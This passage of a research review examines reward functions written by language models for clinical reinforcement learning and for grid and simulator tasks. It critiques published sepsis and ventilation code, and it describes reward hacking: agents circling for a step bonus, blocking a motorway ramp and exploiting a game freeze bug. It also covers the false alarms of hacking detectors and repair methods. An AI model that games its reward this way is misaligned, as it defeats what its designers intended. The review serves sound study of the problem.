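| Expert, process | −13.12 (−14.03 to −12.24) | −24.97 (−26.47 to −23.59) | −38.97 (−51.82 to −26.13) |
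| Expert, combined | −17.73 (−18.93 to −16.63) | −24.30 (−25.59 to −23.20) | −35.57 (−51.75 to −19.90) |
| One-pass, GPT-5 | −28.68 (−31.08 to −25.75) | −21.97 (−24.73 to −19.34) | −39.90 (−53.42 to −26.37) |
| One-pass, Qwen3-Max | −15.17 (−15.82 to −14.52) | −24.06 (−26.98 to −22.04) | −41.15 (−53.77 to −27.98) |
| Direct scoring, GPT-OSS-20B | −17.86 (−18.88 to −17.11) | −20.72 (−22.89 to −18.82) | −38.98 (−52.63 to −25.34) |
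| Structured, GPT-OSS-20B | −12.44 (−13.23 to −11.64) | −18.42 (−20.13 to −16.71) | −39.49 (−52.37 to −26.61) |
| Structured, GPT-4 | −12.37 (−13.12 to −11.63) | −18.96 (−20.77 to −17.13) | −34.73 (−52.70 to −16.53) |

### One-pass code against the experts

In sepsis, Qwen3-Max's code did better than the combined reward, which the researchers regard as the state of the art in manual design, and slightly worse than the process reward. GPT-5's code did much worse than both. In ventilation, both models' code had slightly better estimates than the best expert reward, though the intervals overlap. In dialysis, the intervals for all eight rewards overlap, so the estimates don't show which is best. The researchers kept a tenth of the patients for testing policies, so the dialysis test group has only about 86 people.

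Comparing each model's one-pass reward with each expert reward in each task gives 18 pairs. The intervals are clearly separated in eight pairs, and the one-pass reward is ahead in five of those. Four of the five are wins over the outcome reward, the weakest expert reward in sepsis and ventilation. Overall, the one-pass rewards did about as well as the expert rewards, but they didn't clearly beat the best expert reward in any task.

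"Consistently suboptimal" describes the one-pass rewards better when they are compared with the structured method. In sepsis, both structured rewards clearly beat both one-pass rewards. In ventilation, they clearly beat Qwen3-Max's one-pass reward, but their intervals overlap with that of GPT-5's.

GPT-5's poor sepsis result may come from one bad reward function. The researchers ran their experiments with five random seeds but apparently used only one reward function from each model, and the grid experiments showed how much functions from the same model can differ. The two models' ranking also reversed between sepsis and ventilation. Finding out whether −28.68 is typical of GPT-5 would require training on ten or so functions from each model.

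### The structured method

The structured method takes three steps:

1. **Choose the features.** A language model reads statistics on every variable: its average, how often it is missing, and how strongly it correlates with death and with treatment. It picks the seven most important and gives a reason for each. The researchers repeat this and keep the features that at least 60% of the runs chose. Clinicians then check the features and the reasons.
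2. **Write 20 reward functions.** The prompt supplies the overall formula, and the model fills in the details.
3. **Rank them on recorded data.** A program calculates the total reward that each function would have given to past patients, and compares these totals with how the patients fared.

The third step trains no agents, so it takes far less compute than a search loop like Eureka. But it still picks one reward out of 20, and the prompt contains most of the design, so the result is not a one-pass reward. Comments in the published sepsis function also describe it as combining the best parts of several "champions", which suggests that the leading candidates were merged afterwards.

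The formula is

R = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a),

where Φ is a health score that serves as a potential, C is the cost of the treatment and λ sets how much that cost matters. The health score is

Φ(s, t) = δ(t) × Σ w · S · U,

summed over the chosen features. S rates a measurement from 0 to 1. In the sepsis function, a heart rate of 85 scores 1 and one of 104 scores about 0.6. U reduces the credit for old measurements. With the sepsis function's setting, a six-hour-old lactate result counts for 37% of a fresh one (e⁻¹), because the patient may have changed since. The factor δ(t) halves every 48 hours, so the same health counts for less as the stay goes on.

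The cost C depends on the dose level of each drug. In the sepsis function, C is 0.0625 per hour for the lowest dose of one drug and 0.5 per hour for the highest dose of both.

### Loitering and over-treatment

The structured method is meant to prevent two faults. The first is *loitering*, which means keeping a patient in a safe state without moving them towards discharge. Suppose a reward function gives 0.1 for every hour of stable blood pressure. The total reward is 4.8 for a stable patient who leaves after 48 hours and 12 for one who stays for 120 hours. Rewarding changes in a health score avoids this, because a patient whose score stays the same adds no reward.

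The second fault is *over-treatment*. A reward of 1 for every hour with a mean blood pressure between 70 and 80 encourages an agent to give vasopressors, which raise the pressure whether or not the patient is recovering. A penalty for each dose is supposed to counter this.

The researchers infer loitering from their ranking measures, on which the combined rewards did well for survival but badly for efficient treatment. Those measures use the treatment that doctors gave, so they can't show what a trained agent would do. The researchers also cite low values for the combined reward in ventilation and dialysis, but its estimate was the best of any expert reward in ventilation and nearly the best in dialysis. The sepsis agent also can't discharge patients. It chooses doses, and its records end within 48 hours of the diagnosis.

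The evidence for over-treatment is that policies trained on expert rewards gave higher doses than policies trained on structured rewards. But a reward that penalizes drug use should lower doses, so the difference doesn't establish that the higher doses were too high.

The cure may also go too far. The potential terms cancel along the way, as they did for the robot in the corridor, and leave

G = γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start) − λ Σ γᵗC(aₜ).

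Apart from the treatment cost, the total reward depends only on the first and last hours. If the final potential were set to zero, as Müller and Kudenko recommend, the best policy would be never to treat anyone, because the treatment cost would be the only part of the reward the agent could affect. All the incentive to heal patients therefore comes from how they look in the last recorded hour.

That incentive is small in the published sepsis function. With γ = 0.99 and a 72-hour record, the final potential has a weight of 0.99⁷² × 0.5^(72/48) ≈ 0.17, and the patient's measurements get only a third of that, or about 0.06. Giving the lowest dose of one drug for an hour at the start lowers the return by 0.0625, which outweighs the gain even if the dose cures a desperately ill patient.

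The reward also omits death, so it can favor an early death over survival, the same incentive that led the robot to learn to fall. A patient who dies after 12 hours with a last health score of 0.4, before the time decay, contributes 0.99¹² × 0.5^(12/48) × 0.4 ≈ 0.30 to the return, while one who survives for 72 hours and ends with a perfect score contributes 0.17.

The trained policies probably don't behave this badly. The algorithm used for sepsis and ventilation keeps a policy close to what doctors did in similar cases, so the policy can't withhold treatment from everyone. The ranking step also favoured functions whose totals correlated with survival, and the chosen sepsis reward reached 0.68 on that measure. But a reward that only penalised drug use would correlate with survival too, since sicker patients get more drugs and die more often.

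### Mistakes in the published functions

Some of the published code has faults that a clinician would probably catch. The sepsis function is supposed to penalise low urine output, a sign of failing kidneys, with a score that drops steeply below 40 ml. But the function first rescales each variable to run from 0 to 1 over the range found in the data, which for urine is −3,000 to 4,400 ml. The negative values must come from recording errors or from subtracting fluids. On this scale 40 ml becomes 0.411 and 0 ml becomes 0.405, which are so close that a patient who produces no urine still scores 0.94 out of 1.

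The ventilation function has a similar problem with carbon dioxide in the blood. A comment in the code correctly gives the normal range as 35 to 45 mmHg but then adds that lower is better, and the formula rewards lower values. A normal value of 40 scores 0.52, while 25, which is far too low, scores 0.79. Ventilating a patient too hard can lower carbon dioxide this much, so this term rewards a form of over-treatment that the method was designed to prevent.

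The clinicians in this study checked which features were chosen and why. Urine output and carbon dioxide are sensible choices, but their formulas are faulty. Gemini 3 had the same problem with the formula for insulin doses.

The sepsis and dialysis functions would also crash as printed, because each uses a variable that the code never defines. The versions used in training presumably ran, so they must have differed from the published ones, and the arithmetic above may not apply to them exactly.

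### How far to trust the scores

The value estimates depend on the scoring reward that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. If DeepSeek-R1 got the structured prompt or something like it, its reward would reflect the structured method's ideas about stale data and treatment costs, and would give higher scores to policies trained on those ideas. The results for the process reward also raise doubts about the scoring reward. The researchers found that the total process reward was poorly related to whether patients died, yet the policy trained on it scored −13.12 in sepsis, almost the same as the policy trained on the best structured reward.

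The headline results are improvements over doctors of 77.3% in sepsis, 66.7% in ventilation and 60.3% in dialysis. These figures are large mostly because the comparison is with the doctors, whom every policy beat. By the same calculation, the improvement in sepsis was 72% with Qwen3-Max's one-pass code and 76% with the expert process reward, and the improvement in ventilation was 61% with GPT-5's one-pass code.

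The ranking measures favour the structured method more directly. There are three of them:

- **Survival** is the correlation between a patient's total reward and a mix of survival and stable organ function.
- **Confidence** is higher if patients with older measurements get less reward.
- **Competence** is higher if reward goes to patients who improve with little treatment.

The structured prompt asks for a function with these three properties, and the program then chooses the candidate that best balances them. GPT-5's prompt mentioned none of them, so the structured reward's higher scores are unsurprising. GPT-5's one-pass sepsis code scored higher on survival (0.73 against 0.68), the only one of the three that concerns how patients fared, but lower on competence (0.50 against 0.69).

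The survival measure counts an hour as stable when the SOFA score is less than two points from its value at admission, in either direction. If a patient improves from a score of 10 at admission to 6, the hours at 6 don't count as stable.

The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time and measured the same three scores. Removing the potential lowered the scores most, and in ventilation the confidence score fell from 0.82 to 0.24. These experiments can't show whether any part leads to better treatment. The researchers also didn't run the most useful control for one-pass code, which would be to have GPT-5 write 20 plain drafts and rank them the same way. Without it, we can't tell how much of the structured method's lead comes from its formula and how much from having 20 attempts.

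The policies' rates of agreement with doctors on surviving patients also don't settle which method is better. In sepsis, policies trained on one-pass code from either model agreed with about 27.6% of decisions, and those trained on the best structured reward agreed with 27.7%. In ventilation, the structured rewards led by about three points, with standard deviations of about four. In dialysis, agreement on doses was 66.4% for the structured method with GPT-4 and 54.2% for GPT-5's code, but only 53.8% for the structured method with GPT-OSS-20B.

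That last figure may be a copying mistake. The dialysis results for Qwen3-Max's one-pass code and the structured method with GPT-OSS-20B are identical, including the standard deviations, at 53.82 ± 11.77 for the dose and 70.46 ± 9.84 for whether the machine was on. Two different rewards are very unlikely to produce identical results by chance, and their value estimates differ. Another table in the same paper gives 54.11 ± 9.49 and 54.35 ± 9.18 for the doses. Neither set of figures is evidence that the structured method helped the smaller model.

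In *Reward the Reward Designer*, a 2025 workshop position paper, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup call reward engineering the bottleneck for reinforcement learning on clinical records. They draw guidelines from case studies and want researchers to benchmark and publish reward designs as contributions in their own right. They don't seem to have published an experiment on rewards written by language models. A shared benchmark of the kind they propose would help here, because in *medR* one team chose the expert rewards, the prompts, the ranking measures and the scoring reward.

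### A model that hands out the rewards itself

In the direct-scoring condition, GPT-OSS-20B received a patient's whole record, including whether the patient survived. It divided 15 points (−15 if the patient died) among the steps it rated most important and gave all other steps 0.

The researchers conclude that language models can recognise an abnormal measurement but can't identify which earlier decision caused a later result, which is known as the *credit assignment* problem. Suppose a patient gets too little fluid in hour 5, deteriorates, gets the right drug in hour 9 and survives. A good judge would reward the decision in hour 9 and possibly penalise the one in hour 5. According to the researchers, a model given the outcome tends to reward everything done for a survivor and penalise everything done for a patient who died.

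Direct scoring led to lower agreement with doctors than the structured method in all three tasks, including 50.6% versus 66.4% in dialysis. Its value estimates look more favorable. In ventilation, its estimate was clearly better than those for all three expert rewards, and also better than those for both one-pass functions. In sepsis, its estimate was level with that for the combined reward.

Part of the problem also comes from the instructions, which reveal the outcome and require the rewards for all steps to add up to it. This makes it hard for the model to give a bad decision a low reward when the patient survived. The experiment used one small model, so it is weak evidence about language models in general.

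### Learning a reward from discharge summaries

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a summary of how the illness developed, how well the treatment worked and what problems remain. Tan and colleagues used a language model to turn these summaries into a reward. The model read and graded the summaries, but it wrote no reward code and never saw the hourly measurements.

GPT-OSS-120B, a larger relative of the model above, gave each patient's course a score from 1 to 5:

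- **1:** death after a rapid decline that treatment might have changed
- **2:** death after a long or largely irreversible illness
- **3:** survival with severe unresolved complications
- **4:** survival with partial recovery
- **5:** survival with a good recovery

The model also rated how relevant each summary was to sepsis treatment. Three clinicians scored 150 of the same summaries, and the model agreed with them about as closely as they agreed with one another (0.910 and 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement).

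Tan and colleagues then trained a small neural network on 25,370 intensive care stays (less a fifth kept for testing) to produce a reward for every four-hour step. The network learns from pairs of patients. If patient i has a higher score than patient j, the total rewards Rᵢ and Rⱼ should make that order likely:

P(i better than j) = exp(Rᵢ) / [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)]

With totals of 3 and 1, this probability is about 88%. Pairs get more weight in training when their scores are further apart and both summaries are relevant to sepsis. For example, a pair with scores of 5 and 2 and relevance ratings of 0.9 and 0.5 gets a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.35.

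This avoids the problem with direct scoring. The network looks for patterns across thousands of patients, so nobody has to decide which step deserves the credit for one patient's recovery. The drawback is that the reward is now a neural network, which doctors can't check for errors like the one with urine output.

The learned reward follows recovery more closely than hand-written rewards do. The correlation between a patient's total reward and the days free of organ support was 0.48, compared with 0.38 for a reward based only on death and 0.30 for one based on SOFA and lactate. Its correlation with death was slightly weaker, at −0.57, compared with −0.64 and −0.63 for the other two. When Tan and colleagues shuffled the scores among patients and trained again, all the correlations nearly vanished, so the information did come from the summaries. The reward's strongest correlation, 0.59, was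 with the patient's condition on discharge, but this is partly circular because the model read the sections on the patient's condition and destination at discharge.

In the test that compares doctors' doses with a policy's, the policy trained on this reward had a coefficient of 0.48 for deaths, close to the 0.50 for the two hand-written rewards. It had the strongest associations with organ-support-free days and recovery from shock, and the largest differences were in how much treatment patients got. The effects were smaller among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, but the policies ranked in the same order.

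Tan and colleagues take this to mean that the policy achieves good outcomes with less treatment. Another explanation is that the learned reward treats drugs as a sign of illness. The network's inputs include the doses as well as the patient's condition, and in the records the patients with the worst summaries often got the most drugs. A policy that recommends low doses would then look good on organ-support-free days and recovery from shock, because both depend on when doctors stop the vasopressors, and patients whose doses were close to the policy's advice were by definition on fewer drugs.

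For the sickest patients, the learned reward scored moderate doses higher than minimal ones. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that the reward just gives higher scores to lower doses.

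## Reward hacking in rewards written by language models

Reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward, so an error that looks minor in the code can change what the agent learns to do. The humanoids that kicked a package instead of pushing it were exploiting such an error, and an agent that kept patients stable without helping them recover would be exploiting another.

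### A bonus of 0.02 for walking forward

A reward function that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for DoorKey-8×8 gave the agent 0.02 for every forward step, on top of MiniGrid's reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal. Wang and colleagues report that the agent walked in circles collecting the bonus and solved the task only about 5% of the time. Someone skimming the code could easily think the bonus harmless, because it is only a fiftieth of the maximum goal reward.

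The sums look different over a whole episode. Wang and colleagues trained with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Suppose, for simplicity, that every step earns the bonus. An agent that walks forever gets

0.02 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.

An agent that walks for 30 steps and then reaches a goal worth 1 gets

0.99³⁰ + 0.02 × (1 − 0.99³⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 0.74 + 0.52 = 1.26.

So the best policy under this reward is never to finish. A time limit on the episode only helps if it is short, because circling earns more than 1.26 within about 100 steps. Circling requires turning, which earns nothing, but it is still the better policy. If a third of the steps on both routes are turns, circling is worth 1.33 and reaching the goal is worth 1.09.

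Being closer to the goal makes no difference. An agent next to it can step in and get 1, or walk away and collect b / (1 − γ), where b is the bonus per step. Walking away is better whenever b is greater than 1 − γ, which is 0.01 here. With γ = 0.95, the threshold would be 0.05, and reaching the goal would give the higher return under the same reward function.

A repeated bonus can also do harm even when the intended policy is still optimal. Another of Haiku's drafts, the one whose agent succeeded in 29% of trial episodes, gave 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step the agent held the key with the door still closed. Ignoring a small penalty late in the episode, holding the key forever gives a discounted return of 0.01 / 0.01 = 1. Opening the door and reaching the goal ten steps later gives 0.25 + 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 1.15, so the best policy opens the door. But an agent that has never reached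 the goal has only ever received 0.25 for opening the door, and it can earn up to 1 by waiting.

Wang and colleagues call this fault *reward flooding*. They repeatedly found two faults when they read functions written from the basic prompt, reward flooding and misuse of the interface, but they didn't count how often each occurred. Most of the people who designed rewards for the food-and-water grid world made a similar mistake.

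Paying the bonus only once removes the incentive. Circling is then worth 0.02 and reaching the goal about 0.76.

Rewarding the change in potential also works. Suppose the potential is −0.02 times the number of steps left to the goal, so that it starts at −0.6 for a goal 30 steps away. The shaping terms cancel as they did in the corridor, and in the long run they add up to 0.6 for either policy. Circling forever then has a return of 0.60, and reaching the goal has a return of 0.60 + 0.74 = 1.34.

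### The blocked ramp

Agents hack human-written rewards too. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied nine flawed rewards in four simulators: the Atari game Riverraid and the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators for which Gemini 3 later wrote rewards. Each flawed reward was a *proxy*, a plausible stand-in for a true objective that the researchers also specified. They trained agents on the proxies, using neural networks of different sizes, and scored the agents on the true objective. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

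In one traffic task, cars join a motorway from a ramp, and the agent controls some of them. The true objective includes keeping the average journey time short, but the proxy uses the average speed of all vehicles instead. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that the motorway traffic never had to slow down.

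In a hypothetical example, 20 cars drive at 30 metres per second while one stands still on a blocked ramp, so the average speed is 28.6 metres per second. If the waiting car merges and all 21 slow to 25, the average falls to 25. A proxy reward based on average speed is therefore higher when the ramp stays blocked, even though the people in the stationary car never arrive.

For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of them it fell suddenly at a certain size. Other kinds of capability had similar effects. For example, giving traffic agents finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. But more capable agents didn't always do worse. In Riverraid, where the proxy rewarded staying alive without shooting, larger networks flew better and also scored more points. Some agents there found a bug that froze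 the plane at the start of the level, which let it survive indefinitely without firing.

Whether larger agents earned a lower true reward seemed to depend on the kind of error in the proxy. This happened with only one of the four proxies that measured the right things with the wrong weights, but with four of the five that measured something different or covered only part of the road. The set is small and hand-picked, and in Riverraid longer training eventually did harm under a proxy that had looked safe when only the network size changed. Still, the results suggest checking for missing features before worrying about the exact weights.

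Pan and colleagues also found that most of the proxies were strongly correlated with the true reward, but agents still hacked them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reported ranking scores for the rewards that Gemini 3 wrote in three of these simulators, but they trained no agents on those rewards, so Pan and colleagues' finding is a reason for caution about the scores.

### Whose rewards do agents hack more often?

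No published study seems to compare how often agents hack human-written and model-written rewards. Wang and colleagues tested both kinds on the same tasks, but they report success rates rather than hacking rates, and an agent can fail without hacking, for example by never finding the key. On DoorKey-8×8, every run with the hand-crafted reward succeeded, while at least one of Haiku's drafts led to hacking. However, people had tuned the hand-crafted reward, and nobody had revised the drafts.

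Counting cases of reward hacking also requires a definition of it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, discuss one in which a proxy that correlates with the true objective is hackable if its best policy does worse on that objective than a reference policy does. Under this definition, whether the circling agent counts as a case depends on the choice of reference policy. Its 5% success rate is better than the 2% of an agent trained without shaping, but far worse than the 100% of one trained on the hand-crafted reward.

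Whether a policy counts as reward hacking also depends on the choice of true objective. In Pan and colleagues' insulin task, the proxy covers only the patient's health and leaves out the cost of treatment. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill use the same simulator with cost as the proxy and health as the true objective. A policy that spends freely to keep the patient healthy would be reward hacking in the first study but successful in the second.

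*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) analysed 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments and found that a reward's density and its alignment with the true objective both affected how often agents hacked it. Language models and experts both usually write dense rewards, so this finding doesn't show whose rewards are hacked less often.

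### Detectors and false alarms

An automatic detector usually flags high reward combined with poor performance, as the hacking warning in Wang and colleagues' refinement loop does. That warning would catch the circling agent, but it would also flag an agent that may only need more training. For example, if a function gives 0.5 for the key and 0.5 for the door, an agent that has learned to do both but hasn't yet found the goal averages a reward of about 1 with a success rate near zero.

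To see which warnings helped, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time and repeated the whole procedure with three seeds:

| Warnings given to Haiku | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93% | 71% |
| All except reward hacking | 95% | 100% |
| All except weak shaping | 64% | 100% |
| All except stalled learning | 97% | 18% |

Success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100% without the hacking detector. Wang and colleagues think the detector had been raising false alarms, which led Haiku to rewrite reward functions that already worked. They also suspect that strongly worded warnings can make a model overcorrect.

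The last row of the table is a reason to doubt the 29-point gain. Success on KeyCorridor fell by 53 points when the warning about stalled learning was removed, but removing it could not have caused the drop. The warning needs more than 1,000 trial episodes to appear, and these trials had 500. Differences of this size evidently arise by chance with three seeds. In another test, with up to five seeds, raising the alarm's reward threshold from 0.5 to 1 should have produced fewer false alarms, but average success on KeyCorridor fell from 53% to 48%.

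The false alarms on the running and hopping tasks, which have no success test, are better established. For these tasks, Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with a check on the trend, which triggers a warning if the return in the second half of a trial is more than 10% lower than in the first half, or nearly the same. This ended the false hacking warnings but did not clearly improve performance. The new check also can't detect hacking, because the return rises as an agent gets better at exploiting a loophole.

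When hacking is uncommon, half of the alarms raised by even a fairly accurate detector can be false. Suppose agents hack 10 out of 100 reward functions, and a detector catches nine of them but also flags nine of the 90 sound ones. Nine of its 18 alarms are then false. Shihab and colleagues list false positives among the practical problems with their own countermeasures, which reduced hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled conditions.

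Tests of specific behaviour avoid some of this. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts wrote rewards for simulated driving, and the researchers judged the results with seven tests, including ones for collisions, leaving the track and stopping. They kept the tests out of the reward, so the agents weren't training to pass them. Such tests are easy to interpret, but they catch only the faults that someone thought to list. Pan and colleagues proposed a more general approach: a detector that compares a new policy with a trusted one and flags the new policy if it behaves abnormally.

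Repairs to a reward also need checking. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) covers coding tasks, where the reward comes from running tests on the agent's program. Language models wrote extra tests to close loopholes, but 61.9% of these tests failed on the known correct solution, so training on them would have penalised the right answer.

A similar check for a reward function is to calculate its total for one known success and one known failure before training. With the forward-step bonus, the success scores 1.26 and the failure scores 2, which would have been enough to reject the draft. The hard part is thinking of the right failure in advance.

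### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Instead of rejecting a faulty reward, a designer can keep it and learn a correction. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill introduced a method for this in October 2025, called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It needs a reference policy for comparison, which can be mediocre. Each round has four steps:

1. **Train.** An agent learns from the current reward, which in the first round is the original proxy.
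2. **Record.** A program records episodes from this agent and from the reference policy.
3. **Compare.** A person looks at pairs of episodes, one from each policy, and picks the better one.
4. **Correct.** A neural network g learns an amount to add to the proxy at each step so that the corrected reward agrees with the person's choices. The next round starts from the corrected reward.

Many different corrections would fit the same choices. In the DoorKey example, a person would prefer the episode that reaches the goal, worth 1.26, to endless circling, worth 2. The network could raise the value of the successful episode by more than 0.74 or lower the value of circling by the same amount. The method favours lowering, through the quantity that the network minimises:

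L = L_pref + λ₁ · mean[g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] + λ₂ · mean[g(τ_better)²]

Here g(τ) is the total correction for an episode τ, and L_pref is small when the corrected reward predicts the person's choices well. The λ₁ term penalizes any correction to pairs that the proxy already ranked correctly. The λ₂ term penalizes corrections to the better episode in pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, so most of the correction falls on the worse one.

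A small grid world shows why this helps. The agent has to water tomatoes, but the proxy also gives reward for standing at a sprinkler that only makes the tomatoes look watered. The reference policy waters only a few tomatoes. Without the two extra terms, the correction raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, and the agent learned to visit the same few tomatoes without exploring further. With the extra terms, the correction mostly removed the reward for the sprinkler, and the agent found the other tomatoes.

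Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in this grid world and in the pandemic, insulin and traffic simulators. After two rounds, it did better than every alternative, including learning a reward from comparisons alone, in all but the traffic simulator, where it matched that alternative. By the end, it had matched or beaten all the alternatives in all four environments and had produced policies better than the reference policy. Using an untrained network with random behaviour as the reference worked about as well as using a sensible policy.

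The method needs an informative reward to start from. In the grid world, it didn't reach good performance when it started from a random reward. First drafts from language models should meet this requirement because they are usually partly right, but all the proxy rewards in these tests came from people.

Its main drawback is the amount of feedback it needs. Two rounds took 722 comparisons in the traffic simulator, 3,042 in the insulin simulator and 12,482 in the pandemic simulator. At one minute each, the pandemic comparisons would take a person over 200 hours. The comparisons would also be difficult, since each one in the insulin simulator involves two records of almost a week each. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore generated all the answers from the ground-truth reward, with some random noise. In the grid world, slightly more noise made no difference, but performance dropped when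 they doubled the noise, which is enough to lower the share of correct answers from 90% to 75%.

The repair may also not last. In the insulin simulator, agents trained on the repaired reward for much longer than in the repair rounds eventually got worse, presumably because they found faults that no comparison had covered. The method also can't make a reward safe before the first agent runs, because each round involves training a new agent.

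### What a reviewer can see in the code

Reward code that a language model writes is at least readable. A reviewer can find the line that adds 0.02, see that the agent can collect that amount again on the next step, and divide 0.02 by 1 − γ to get its long-run value. The reviewer can then change only that line. A repaired reward loses some of this advantage because part of it is now a neural network.

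A reviewer can spot some faults only by knowing the data or the environment as well as the reward. The urine-output score in *medR*'s sepsis function looks sensible until someone works out what 0 ml becomes after rescaling. The Riverraid bug was in the game itself, so reading the reward would not have revealed it.

The blocked ramp also shows that reading a reward's code can reveal a loophole but not whether a particular agent will find it. Pan and colleagues note that average speed and journey time both seem, at first glance, to encourage fast traffic. A very careful reviewer might still have thought of the ramp. But the small and large networks were trained on the same reward, and only the large ones blocked it.

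Nobody seems to have measured how many such faults human reviewers catch in model-written rewards. The closest evidence is Muslimani and colleagues' experiment with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, but people wrote the reward functions in that experiment. Practitioners were worse at choosing between reward functions when they saw only the functions, as a code reviewer would, than when they also saw the coefficient.
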